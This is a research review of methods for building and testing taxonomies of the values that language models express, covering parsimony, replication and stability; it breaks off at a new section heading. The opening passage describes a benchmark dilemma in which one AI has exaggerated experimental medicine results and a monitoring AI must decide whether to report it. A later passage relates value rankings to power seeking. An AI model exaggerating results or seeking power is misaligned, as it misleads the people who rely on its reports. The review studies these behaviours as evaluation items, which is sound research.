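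The test uses 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. In one, a monitoring AI finds that another AI has exaggerated the results of an experimental medicine, and reporting this would end treatment for terminally ill children. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and identified the values behind each action. People who checked 150 of the dilemmas gave an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the values supported the actions, with a weighted kappa of 0.61.

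Each choice counts as a match between values. If the model reports the exaggeration, truthfulness beats protection. Over thousands of matches, each value gets a rating under Elo, the system used to rank chess players, in which a win against a highly rated opponent brings more points. The labels are attached to the actions rather than to the model's writing, so they are the same for all models, and a labelling error can't favor one model's writing style.

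The ratings have two drawbacks. They are relative, so they show whether a model puts privacy above care but not how strongly it holds either. And an action usually has several values behind it, so a value can rate highly because it often accompanies another that the model favors. If care and protection often support the same action, their ratings will rise and fall together regardless of which one influenced the model's choice.

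Some of the 16 classes hardly separate the leading models. Chiu and colleagues found that all of them rank privacy first or second and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Care separates them much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 rank it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranks it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. In one dilemma, the model is a writing teacher told to grade only technique, and a student's essay contains a disguised plea for help with a troubled home. Of these four models, only the two that rank care highly chose to report it. A difference like this would matter to the student, even if care had little effect on an average across all 16 classes.

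Extra reasoning barely changed a model's ranking of values. Models of different sizes within a family mostly agreed too, with exceptions in Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral. Context had more effect. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when an action affected humans than when it affected other AI systems, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower. These shifts are comparable to the gap between models on care, so a single ranking for each model leaves out much of the variation between contexts.

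### Whether the rankings predict risky behavior

Chiu and colleagues hope that value rankings can serve as an early warning of harmful behavior. They first looked within the dilemmas, using relative risk, which is the probability of a risky behavior when a given value is behind an action divided by its probability when that value isn't. Power seeking is 78% less likely when truthfulness is behind an action (a relative risk of 0.22) but nearly three times as likely when creativity is (2.89). Privacy violations are nearly twice as likely when care is behind an action (1.98).

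Some of these results are close to circular, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the values and the risky behaviors to the same actions. If it labels an action as truthful, it is unlikely to also label it "deception". The result for care is more informative, because care doesn't by definition involve invading someone's privacy. That result fits cases where a model interferes in a person's life for that person's own good.

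The better test uses HarmBench, a separate benchmark of whether models comply with harmful requests, such as requests for help with cybercrime. For 28 models, Chiu and colleagues correlated the Elo rating of each value with the HarmBench score. Six of the 16 values had correlations significant at the 5% level. Models that prioritized privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) or respect (0.40) in the dilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench, while models that prioritized care (−0.48), learning (−0.49) or sustainability (−0.55) tended to be less safe.

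Sixteen tests should produce about one false positive by chance. Six would be more than chance explains if the tests were independent, but a rise in one value's rating pushes others down. With the correction Huang and colleagues used for their residuals, the threshold for 28 models would be a correlation of about 0.54, and only sustainability would pass. Several of the models also come from the same families, so there are fewer than 28 independent cases.

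Even a strong correlation could come from a shared cause. Developers who invest heavily in safety training may end up with models that protect privacy and also refuse to help criminals, without one leading to the other. The correlation might still be good enough for an early warning. The rankings would be useful in practice if they added to what a buyer or regulator already knows, such as a model's developer and size. Predicting the HarmBench scores of new models from those two facts, and then again with the value ratings included, would test this.

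## Parsimony: how few categories are enough

A scheme is parsimonious for a given purpose if no scheme with fewer categories would serve that purpose as well. Anyone can shorten a list by merging its entries, so judging parsimony requires both counting the categories and checking how much of the model's behavior the shorter list still describes.

### Short lists and good compressions

Huang and colleagues use five top-level categories, but they note that many of their values also fit the shorter framework of "helpful, harmless and honest" that guides Claude's training. Accessibility goes with helpfulness, elderly welfare with harmlessness, and historical accuracy with honesty. Lists this short are easy to remember, but a reader who knows only that a reply expressed helpfulness can't tell whether it was accessible, efficient or thorough.

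A good compression lets the reader recover much of that detail, which is possible only when values tend to occur together. Suppose two value labels vary equally and have a correlation of r across conversations, and a researcher replaces them with their sum. The sum keeps this share of their variation:

(1 + r) / 2

The sum keeps 90% if r is 0.8 but only 50% if the labels are unrelated, which is the same as the researcher would keep by dropping one label.

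Labels with similar meanings don't always occur in the same conversations. Huang and colleagues grouped labels by meaning and put efficiency among the practical values. Anthropic built its four axes from values that occur together. Efficiency has one of the largest weights at the rigor end of its warmth axis, alongside accuracy and transparency.

Studies that use Schwartz's values usually decide in advance how to reduce answers to value scores. *Do LLMs Have Values?* marks each survey item as counting for or against one or more of his ten values, then adds or subtracts a model's answers accordingly. It repeats this for 625 prompt backgrounds, made by combining four features of the situation at five levels each. The result is always ten scores, whether or not the answers vary along those ten dimensions. Reconstructing the original answers from the scores would show how much information the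 conversion loses.

### What 15% of the variation means

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after controlling for task, topic and user values. If those controls had removed 40% of the original variation, for example, the axes would capture 9% of the total.

The four axes compress the 339 labels well compared with what uncorrelated labels would allow. If the labels were uncorrelated and equally variable, any four of them would account for 4/339, or about 1.2%, of the variation. The axes account for 15%, nearly 13 times as much and the equivalent of about 51 uncorrelated labels. Chance correlations can't explain the difference, because with 309,815 conversations they would raise the 1.2% only to about 1.3%.

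The standard assumes that all labels vary equally. A label that applies to 30% of conversations varies far more than one that applies to 1%, so a few common labels can dominate the analysis unless it first puts all labels on the same scale. Suppose 30 labels each occur in 30% of conversations and the other 309 each occur in 1%. Four of the common labels alone would then account for 9% of the variation, and 15% would be a much weaker result.

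Percentages from collections of different sizes aren't comparable, because the baseline depends on the size. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found that two dimensions account for 72.5% of the variation among ten value directions inside a language model. If the ten directions were unrelated, two dimensions would account for about 20%, so 72.5% is less than four times the baseline.

Even if the four axes compress the labels well, they predict individual values poorly. If all labels are on the same scale, the axes explain an average of 15% of a label's variation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between predicted and actual labels, and reduces the typical prediction error by only 8%. The share explained also varies widely between values. Most of the 339 values have little weight on any one axis, so someone who knows a conversation's position on all four can make a fair guess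 about encouragement or accuracy but can infer little about most other values.

Adding a few more axes wouldn't capture much more of the variation. Anthropic chose the four axes that capture the most, and they average 3.75% each, so a fifth axis can't capture more than that. Capturing half of the variation would take at least 14 axes, and probably many more, since each new axis usually adds less than the one before.

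The 85% of variation that the axes miss comes partly from values that Claude expresses independently of the others and partly from labelling errors, which no axis can predict. If half of the variation in a typical label came from such errors, the axes would capture about 30% of the rest. Labelling the same conversations twice and checking how often the labels change would give an estimate of that noise.

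The four axes also save effort for readers but not for labellers. To place a new conversation on them, a model still has to make a yes-or-no decision on each of the 339 values, while Schwartz's basic scheme needs only ten decisions. Four numbers may be too few even for readers, because a conversation can show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution. Scoring those four qualities separately would be clearer and would bring the total to six numbers.

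### How Ye and colleagues arrived at five factors

While Anthropic compressed the values of one developer's models, Ye and colleagues tried to find a short list of values for language models in general, which they claim works better than Schwartz's. Their method, the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, adapts an old technique from personality research. Psychologists assumed that people develop words for the differences between people that matter, so they collected such words from dictionaries, had people rate themselves on them, and looked for ratings that rise and fall together. Ye and colleagues replace the dictionary with text written by language models, and the self-ratings with an automatic analysis of what the models write.

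Ye and colleagues began by collecting model outputs from four existing sources, including answers to requests for advice and responses from a safety dataset. They used a language model to break free text into "perceptions", short statements that each reflect a value, such as "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects." They then used a second model, Kaleido, to identify the values behind the perceptions. One of the sources, ValueLex, instead supplied values that models had listed when asked directly. Together the sources gave 1,183 different values. Removing near-duplicates, by keeping the more frequent value of each pair, left 123.

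Ye and colleagues then measured those 123 values in 33 models, giving each model 21 different instructions about what kind of assistant to be, for 693 combinations of model and instruction. Each combination answered 123 requests for advice, one written for each value. ValueLlama, the labelling model that also appears in Chetvergov and colleagues' comparison, then rated how far the answers supported or opposed every value.

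Finally, Ye and colleagues applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the values that varies most across the subjects, then the next one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These sums are the components, and a value's loading is the strength of its link to one of them. The variation per component leveled off at the fifth or sixth, and they kept five, which they call factors.

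The table shows what each factor contains and, in the last column, its strongest correlations with Schwartz's values, measured in the same subjects. The alpha column is explained below.

| Factor | Values with high loadings | Number of values | Alpha | Strongest correlations with Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | 0.957 | Benevolence 0.65, universalism 0.41 |
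| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure; stability (negative) | 24 | 0.919 | Security −0.78, conformity −0.72, self-direction 0.60 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 15 | 0.842 | Security 0.62, conformity 0.42 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | 0.761 | Achievement 0.66, stimulation 0.31 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 4 | 0.722 | Universalism 0.47, hedonism −0.27 |

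Much of this resembles Schwartz's theory. Risk-taking is close to his dimension of openness to change versus conservation, because it rises with self-direction and stimulation and falls with security, conformity and tradition. Ye and colleagues also found that their factors can be arranged in a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following.

The instructions probably contributed to the resemblance. Nineteen of the 21 told the model to answer as an assistant that desires one of Schwartz's 19 values, such as an exciting life or a safe and stable society. The other two were a default instruction and one about animal welfare. Much of the variation in the data therefore likely comes from Schwartz's own categories. Ye and colleagues had good reason to use such instructions, because 33 models under a single default instruction would be far too few to identify factors among 123 values. But the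 factors describe how models vary when told to adopt different values, which may not be how they differ without such instructions.

Rationality is the clearest addition to Schwartz's list, and it fills the gap in epistemic values that appears in Claude's conversations. Its low correlations with Schwartz's values show only that it varies independently of them. Ye and colleagues connect these correlations to the greater rationality that models show in many situations, but a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. The factor is also narrow, since accuracy, knowledge and honesty all belong to social responsibility, which contains nearly half of the values kept.

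Such a broad factor may arise because developers train models to be fair, kind, honest and accurate all at once, so better-trained models score higher on everything. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, reports that such training makes models' expressed values more uniform. If this training explains the factor, five categories may be enough for these models because of it, and models trained differently might need more.

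### What the short list leaves out

The table accounts for 92 of the 123 values that Ye and colleagues found in model outputs. They removed the other 31, about a quarter, from the finished system to obtain clear loadings and reliable factors.

This weakens their evidence on coverage, which concerns the full list of 123 values. They drew 512 real conversations from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M and looked for each value. Every conversation matched at least six of them, while Schwartz's ten values covered only 93% of conversations. But a list of 123 values is likely to match more conversations than a list of ten, and the test doesn't show what the five factors cover. The average conversation also matched 47.6 of the 123 values, compared with the four that Huang and colleagues' model typically identified, which suggests that the detector counts values as present very easily.

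The removals also affect Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of internal consistency. It shows whether the values assigned to one factor rise and fall together. For k values with an average correlation of r̄, all on the same scale, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

All five factors meet the customary minimum of 0.7. But Ye and colleagues removed some values partly to reach it, so the result is less impressive than it would be for a list chosen on other grounds.

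Alpha also rises with the number of values, even when their average correlation stays the same. Solving the formula for the average correlation gives about 0.34 for social responsibility and 0.39 for rationality. Rationality has the lowest alpha, even though its values are the most closely related, because it has only four of them. A factor with 43 values would reach the 0.7 threshold with an average correlation of about 0.05. So a high alpha for a very broad category is weak evidence that one number describes it well.

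### The structure test

Ye and colleagues compared their system with Schwartz's in three tests. One of these, the structure test, uses confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a fixed assignment of values to factors reproduces the correlations in the data. The usual measures of fit are calculated from χ², which grows with the gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. For a correct model, χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom (df), the number of variances and correlations to be explained minus the number of quantities the model estimates.

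The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than a baseline in which no values are correlated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the misfit over the degrees of freedom and the sample size n:

RMSEA = √( (χ² − df) / (df (n − 1)) )

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, reward a model for making the data likely (L is the likelihood) and charge it for every quantity k that it estimates:

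AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

They are direct measures of parsimony, but they have no threshold, and comparing them makes sense only for models of the same data.

| Measure | Customary threshold | Schwartz, four groups | Schwartz, ten values | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.90, ideally 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| RMSEA | At most 0.08, ideally 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
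| AIC | None; lower is better | 340 | 324 | 265 |
| BIC | None; lower is better | 1484 | 1464 | 1145 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their system fits better than the other two. It has the best CFI of the three but slightly the worst RMSEA. All three CFI values are far below the customary threshold, so none of the systems describes the correlations adequately. The low values don't make the five factors useless, though, because long questionnaires often miss that threshold when the standard model lets each item belong to only one factor.

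The comparison also favors the new system. The 123 values came from Ye and colleagues' own list, which includes values such as logic, efficiency and user-centeredness that Schwartz never claimed his categories cover. An embedding model assigned the values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning, and a value assigned to the wrong category would lower the fit even if the categories are sound. Human labellers who could answer "none" would have given Schwartz's scheme a fairer test.

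The new system, in contrast, seems to have been tested without the values that fit it badly. BIC minus AIC equals k(ln n − 2), where k is the number of quantities a model estimates. If n is 693, the published figures imply that k is 252 for Schwartz's four groups and 194 for the five factors. A standard model with v values and m correlated factors estimates 2v + m(m − 1)/2 quantities. The four groups match this exactly with all 123 values, and the five factors match it with 92. Although inferred from rounded numbers, this suggests that Schwartz's groups had to account for the 31 values that Ye and colleagues had removed from their own system. CFI also tends to fall as the number of values rises, while RMSEA tends to improve, so both differences are in the direction that a shorter list would produce.

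For the ten values, the same calculation gives 251 quantities, which matches 103 values. That would explain why AIC is slightly better for the ten values than for the four groups, while CFI is much worse. Because the two models have almost the same number of estimated quantities, the measures could not conflict in this way if they described the same data.

Ye and colleagues also used different subjects for the two systems. They built the five factors from half of the data and tested them on the other half, but they tested Schwartz's values on all of it. Holding data back was sensible, since a system always fits the data it came from. But the different subjects and the different lists of values together make the AIC and BIC comparison meaningless.

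The precaution may also have been weaker than it looks. Unless they split the data by model, the same 33 models appear in both halves. Half of the 693 subjects is also too few to meet the rule they followed, at least five subjects per variable, so they resampled to reach the required number. Resampling repeats existing subjects and adds no new information about how values are related.

A fairer test would be to divide the models into two groups, use the first to drop each scheme's worst-fitting values, and compare the schemes on the second. Schwartz's categories might still do worse, particularly on epistemic values.

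### Predicting safety

The safety test is the most useful of the three, because its outcome is measured separately from the values. A simple classifier had to pick which of two models scored as safer on the benchmark SALAD-Bench. It was right 87% of the time with the five factors, 81% with Schwartz's four groups and 74% with his ten values. These figures vary by 9, 15 and 16 points respectively.

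If these are standard deviations over repeated trials, the spreads overlap heavily. If the results are also roughly normal and independent, a random trial with the five factors would beat a random trial with the four groups about 63% of the time. Enough trials can establish a small difference in averages despite this overlap, but new trials on the same models add little independent evidence. Ye and colleagues list safety scores for 17 models, which form only 136 pairs, and several of the models are closely related. Reporting how often each system won on the same division of the models would have been more informative than separate averages.

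Schwartz's ten values predict safety less accurately than his four groups, even though the ten contain more information if the group scores are averages of the ten values. This is probably due to overfitting, because with so few models, a classifier with ten inputs finds chance patterns that don't hold for new models. The test therefore favors short lists, and some of the five factors' lead over the ten values comes from having half as many inputs. The four groups are a better comparison, and the five factors lead them by six points.

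The classifier gives positive weights to social responsibility, rule-following and rationality, and negative weights to risk-taking and self-competence. All five weights are between 0.74 and 0.89 in absolute value, so no single factor stands out.

### Training a model toward a value profile

In the last test, Ye and colleagues trained a language model to express a target profile and then measured how helpful and harmless it had become. Their target was the profile closest to the responses people preferred, and farthest from the ones they rejected, in about 16,000 pairs. Training rewarded the model for answers whose measured values were near the target. They ran this once with their own factors and once with Schwartz's ten values, and also listed the original result of an earlier study that had used Schwartz's values.

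| Value system | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, earlier study | 2.15 | −1.52 |
| Schwartz, new procedure | 2.13 | −1.40 |
| Five factors | 2.16 | −1.26 |

Higher is better in both columns. The five factors score higher, but the difference in helpfulness is tiny, and the published comparison gives no margin of error. Changing the procedure while keeping Schwartz's values improved harmlessness by 0.12, almost as much as the 0.14 gained by switching to the five factors. A gap of 0.14 could therefore depend on details of the training.

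The targets raise another doubt. For Schwartz's values, the new procedure set hedonism to the maximum of 1.0 and achievement to 0, the reverse of the earlier study. Ye and colleagues say the two sets of targets closely match, which is true of the other eight values. But if the new run trained a model to be as hedonistic as possible, that target may have worsened the results for Schwartz's system. For the five factors, every target is at one end of the scale, including the maximum for self-competence, the factor with the most negative weight in the safety test. Five categories were enough for the training procedure to work, but at this level of detail it could only push each one to an extreme.

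### Evidence from outside the group

All three tests depend on the same measuring method, which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. Five of that study's six researchers also worked on the five-factor system. The method uses a labelling model, ValueLlama, which did only slightly better than chance when Chetvergov and colleagues later checked it against human labels. That check covered single answers, whereas Ye and colleagues average over 123 answers per subject. Averaging would reduce random error but not any consistent bias.

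Evidence about the categories themselves is indirect. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* lists the system among new bottom-up taxonomies for language models but doesn't test it. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) examines the rival scheme by identifying a direction in a language model's internal activity for each of Schwartz's ten values and comparing the directions. Values from the same broad group have similar directions, which supports reducing the ten to four. But some values that Schwartz places in opposition, including security and self-direction, also have similar directions.

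In Ye and colleagues' measurements of what models write, those two values correlate with risk-taking in opposite directions, security at −0.78 and self-direction at 0.60. The two studies used different models, so they don't directly conflict. A model may also represent two values similarly because both are about how to live, yet still treat them as alternatives when it gives advice. For a taxonomy of behavior, the written responses are more relevant evidence.

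Researchers have not settled on the shorter list. *Do LLMs Have Values?*, from September 2026, still reduces its data to Schwartz's ten values, which lets it compare models with people on the same scale. *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, from June 2026, also ranks statements for both people and models. It organizes the statements using Schwartz's circle and broadens what they cover using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, and Morality-as-Cooperation, which derives them from problems of living together. Profiles can then be compared on a small number of categories that don't have to describe everything a statement expresses.

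## Replication: whether the same categories appear when a taxonomy is rebuilt

A scheme replicates when its categories reappear after someone rebuilds it, either from new data or by having other people work on the same data. Choosing between ten, five and four categories would be easier if researchers working separately kept arriving at the same ones. Replication differs from stability, which concerns a model's profile within a fixed scheme.

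Ye and colleagues measured their five factors in 17 models with two very different sets of prompts, one about values and one designed to provoke unsafe answers. The correlation between a model's two profiles averaged 0.87. Because both measurements used the same five factors, this figure measures how stable the profiles are, though Ye and colleagues interpret it as consistency in the structure of their system. Testing for replication would mean repeating the factor analysis on the second set of answers and checking whether five similar factors came out.

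### What can change the categories

Several choices in building a bottom-up scheme can change the result. The corpus limits which values can be found, and the extraction prompt limits which of those get a label. The stricter prompt in *Values in the Wild*, which skips ordinary good service, would have left far fewer practical values to group. The embedding model affects which labels count as similar. People also edit the category names, which matters because readers compare schemes mostly by name.

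The number of categories is often a choice too. Huang and colleagues used k-means, a clustering method that returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, and they specified five top-level categories in advance. A replication can therefore test the content of their categories but not the number. Ye and colleagues chose five factors after seeing where the variation leveled off, so their number depends at least partly on the data.

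Chance also affects the categories, because k-means usually starts from random positions and a language model may name the same cluster differently on a second try. Rerunning the procedure on the same labels would show how much the categories vary by chance.

Anthropic has in fact grouped the same 3,307 labels twice. The mostly automatic procedure of 2025 produced 266 first-level clusters, and a manual grouping in 2026 produced 339. The different counts don't show that the groupings conflict, since the newer list may simply split some of the older clusters. A proper comparison would take every pair of labels and check whether the two groupings agree on putting them together or keeping them apart. There are about 5.5 million pairs, and almost all of them are apart in any grouping this fine. If the clusters were equal in size, two random groupings would agree on 99.4% of the pairs. The usual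 remedy, the adjusted Rand index, has the same form as kappa:

ARI = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

A is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, and Aₑ is the share expected from random groupings with the same cluster sizes. Even a high score would show only that the grouping step replicates, because both groupings start from labels that Claude extracted from one week of conversations.

### How lexical studies use replication

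Psychologists have long tested replication by repeating lexical studies, the dictionary-based method that Ye and colleagues adapted, in other languages with different dictionaries and speakers. A factor that appears in only one language may come from that language's vocabulary or from the sample. If a five-factor solution keeps reappearing and a seven-factor solution doesn't, that is a reason to prefer five. In personality research, studies of English words popularized five broad factors, while studies in several other languages supported a sixth, for honesty and humility.

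To decide whether two factors are the same, researchers can compare the loadings of words that the two languages share. The standard measure is the congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of word i in each language. Suppose honesty, loyalty and wit have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on a Dutch factor, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 on a Spanish one. The coefficient is 0.89. By the customary standards, that is enough to call the factors similar (0.85) but not enough to call them the same (0.95), because wit belongs to only one of them.

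Boele De Raad's group compared value taxonomies from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain in 2016, and argued that the lexical approach might avoid problems with starting from a theory. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), Schwartz largely dismissed those problems and pointed to links between the group's findings and his own theory. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues replied to each of his points in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (2017), and discussed how well each approach covers the domain of values.

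Schwartz's categories are fixed in advance, so they can't fail to reappear when he tests them with his own questionnaire, which has items only for his values. Their arrangement in a circle could fail to reappear, but it has held up in many countries, a far better record of replication than that of any scheme built from model outputs. A lexical study also tests the categories themselves, because it could have produced ones unlike his. All of this evidence is about people, so it can't show that either his list of values or their circular arrangement fits a language model.

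### The same procedure with other material

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, came close to rebuilding *Values in the Wild* from other data. They reused its clustering algorithm and embedding model but started from 5,728 dilemmas posted in four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma has two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the core value behind each option, in this case fulfillment and stability. This produced 2,288 distinct values, which they grouped into 175 clusters, then 33, then four: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

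Practical and epistemic values make up more than half of the values Claude expresses, but neither has a top-level category here. The material probably explains much of this, since a decision such as whether to leave a small town doesn't involve choosing between a clear answer and an unclear one. The extraction prompt contributes too, because it asks for one core motive per option, which excludes values expressed in how an answer is written. Chen and colleagues also changed the labelling model and asked for four top-level categories instead of five. With so many differences, it's unclear from the comparison which one removed the two categories. Grouping the 2,288 labels again into five categories would at least test whether the number of categories matters.

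Chen and colleagues take their categories' alignment with Schwartz's four broader groups (openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence) as a sign that the scheme is theoretically coherent. The match would be stronger evidence if the number four had come from the data, but they chose it for clarity and coverage. GPT-4o also proposed the category names, and the researchers then edited them by hand. The model's training data presumably included a good deal about Schwartz, and "benevolence", "security" and "achievement" are all his terms. A better test would be to have people sort the 2,288 labels by Schwartz's definitions, without regard to the category names, and see whether the same labels end up together.

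Two of the researchers checked the grouping by independently sorting 458 of the values into the four categories. They agreed on 92.4% of them (kappa 0.896), and where they agreed, the automatic hierarchy matched their choice 96.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the categories are clear, at least for sorting short labels. But the researchers were given the four categories, so the check measures how reliably values can be sorted into them. People who had only the list of values might have divided it quite differently.

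Whether a scheme replicates matters because researchers state their findings in its categories. Chen and colleagues gave the dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and had each model choose an option. For every pair of categories i and j, they calculated Rᵢⱼ, the share of dilemmas between the two in which the model chose the option behind i. A category's overall score is its average against the other three:

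Rᵢ = (Rᵢⱼ + Rᵢₖ + Rᵢₗ) / 3

Benevolence and connection scored lowest in all three models, significantly below every other category. Exploration and growth scored significantly higher than security and stability, but not significantly higher than achievement and impact. Chen and colleagues worry that advice from such models could push many people toward self-development at the expense of relationships.

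By contrast, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked care among their top three of 16 values in the dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues. Different model versions may explain part of the contrast, but the categories also differ. "Benevolence and connection" includes commitment and "perseverance in love", so a model scores lower on it for advising someone to leave an unhappy relationship, even though such advice can be caring. "Care second" therefore describes the models' scores on this category, and might not hold under a scheme that separated loyalty from concern for a person's welfare.

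### Themes that recur

Since similar names can hide different contents, the table follows individual values through three schemes.

| Value | Huang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Social | Social responsibility | Benevolence and connection |
| Safety | Protective | Risk-taking (negative) | Security and stability |
| Personal autonomy | Personal | Risk-taking | Exploration and growth |
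| Personal growth | Personal | Social responsibility | Exploration and growth |
| Efficiency | Practical | Rule-following | – |
| Logic | Epistemic | Rationality | – |

Concern for other people recurs most clearly across the three schemes. All three also include safety, though Ye and colleagues treat it as the opposite of risk-taking. Logic appears in both schemes built from model outputs but not in the one built from people's dilemmas, which fits the idea that epistemic values are especially important for describing assistants.

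Two of the schemes group autonomy with personal growth, and the third separates them. Huang et al. and Chen et al. grouped labels by similarity of meaning, while Ye et al. grouped values that rise and fall together across models. Because these methods measure different relationships, a mismatch between their results is weaker evidence against a scheme than a mismatch between two runs of the same method would be.

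An older scheme, ValueLex (Biedma et al., 2024), has only three main dimensions: competence, character and integrity. Biedma and colleagues asked models directly for the words that best represent their value systems, then inferred which values belong together from how often models listed them together. Competence has rough counterparts in the later schemes, such as "self-competence" and "achievement and impact". Character and integrity are too general to match with any single category.

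Ye and colleagues object that direct questions don't bring out all of a model's values. They found no close match for achievement, self-direction or hedonism in ValueLex's word list. They also assigned each word to the nearest of Schwartz's ten values, and found that the values models listed together mostly didn't match the arrangement of his circle. This mismatch would count against ValueLex only if models should resemble people, which is still in question. A simpler reason to distrust the method is that a model asked for a short list of words will tend to avoid near-synonyms, so two similar values may seldom appear together even if the model expresses both in its advice.

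The two schemes are not fully independent either. ValueLex supplied 745 of the 1,183 different values from which Ye and colleagues chose their 123. But those 745 made up only about 4% of all value mentions, and the selection favored frequent values, so they probably had limited influence on the final factors.

Some themes may recur because the studies used similar labelling models. Huang and colleagues used Claude to name the values, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Ye and colleagues used the specialized models Kaleido and ValueLlama to identify and measure them. These models all learned from overlapping text, and two of the schemes share an embedding model. Agreement between the schemes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies in unrelated languages.

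The vocabulary could also produce the agreement. In the procedure Huang and colleagues describe, each distinct label enters the grouping once, whether it occurred in 23% of conversations or in a handful. The categories therefore depend on which words the labelling model used, and hardly at all on how often Claude expressed each value. Researchers could test this by running the same procedure on value words from a dictionary. If the five domains appeared again, they would reflect the English vocabulary for values rather than anything particular to Claude.

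### Whether models reproduce Schwartz's circle

For a theory-driven scheme, the arrangement of the values has to replicate. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The models answered a 57-item questionnaire with three items for each of the 19 values. Each item describes a person, and the model rates how much that person is like it on a scale from 1 to 6. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times for every prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary at random.

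The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across the 300 runs. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. They compared this map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, on which the values form a rough circle in the expected order. They rotated and shifted the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between matching points to get a score, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

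| Prompt | What the model was told | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing beyond the questionnaire's instructions | 0.42–0.92 |
| Demographic | To answer as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Persona | To answer as a character that the model had invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Name | To answer as someone with a given title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Value anchor | To answer as someone who holds a particular value | 0.10–0.23 |

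If the researchers scaled both maps to the same size, as is standard for this method, two unrelated maps of 19 points would score about 0.92 on average. GPT-4's worst score with the basic prompt is 0.92, so its map may have been unrelated to the human one. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B reached 0.10, both with value anchors. That score corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 between the two sets of positions.

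An anchor names one value, for example "obeying all rules and laws", and does not specify the others. Rozen and colleagues found that the anchored value gets the highest score, its neighbors on the circle score nearly as high, and values on the far side score lowest. A sine curve fits this pattern well, with Gemma 2 9B as a partial exception.

This pattern is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose that anchoring a model on the value at angle θₐ changes its score for value j in proportion to cos(θₐ − θⱼ). If the anchors are evenly spread around the circle, the correlation between the scores for values j and k across all anchors is

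r(j, k) = cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

Neighboring values then have correlations close to 1 and opposite values have correlations close to −1, which matches Schwartz's arrangement. The researchers set the spread of the anchors by taking them from his list, but the models produced the decline in scores with distance, since no prompt mentioned the other 18 values. The result therefore shows that these models can predict how a person who holds one value would probably feel about the others, but not that the same trade-offs govern the advice they give when nobody has assigned them a value.

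The poor result with the basic prompt also does not show that models lack such a structure. Rozen and colleagues report that this prompt often produced either almost no variation between runs or inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. The inconsistent answers are a problem for anyone who treats a model as an individual with settled priorities. But when answers barely vary, the correlations are uninformative. A person who gave identical answers 300 times would produce no circle either, because the circle describes how values vary across a population.

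Ye and colleagues used anchors adapted from the same study for 19 of their 21 instructions, so the circular pattern among their five factors is not independent confirmation. In studies of models' internal activity, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found a fairly good match with the circle, but *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* found that models represented some opposed values in similar ways.

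A more direct test would give many different models the same requests for advice, with no persona or anchor, and correlate the values in their answers across models, so that the variation came from the models themselves. The models would need to come from many developers, because closely related versions add little independent evidence. The test would also need a labelling method that doesn't confuse neighboring values. The labelling models in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* mistook neighbors for each other about twice as often as chance would predict, and such errors could create part of the circle on their own.

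## Stability: whether value profiles hold across prompts and formats

Stability is the degree to which a model's value profile stays the same when the prompts or format change but the underlying question does not. Even with a fixed set of categories, a profile can change from one prompt to the next. If a study reports that a model ranks security above achievement, readers need to know whether rewording the questions would reverse that order and whether the order also holds in the advice the model writes.

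### Two measures

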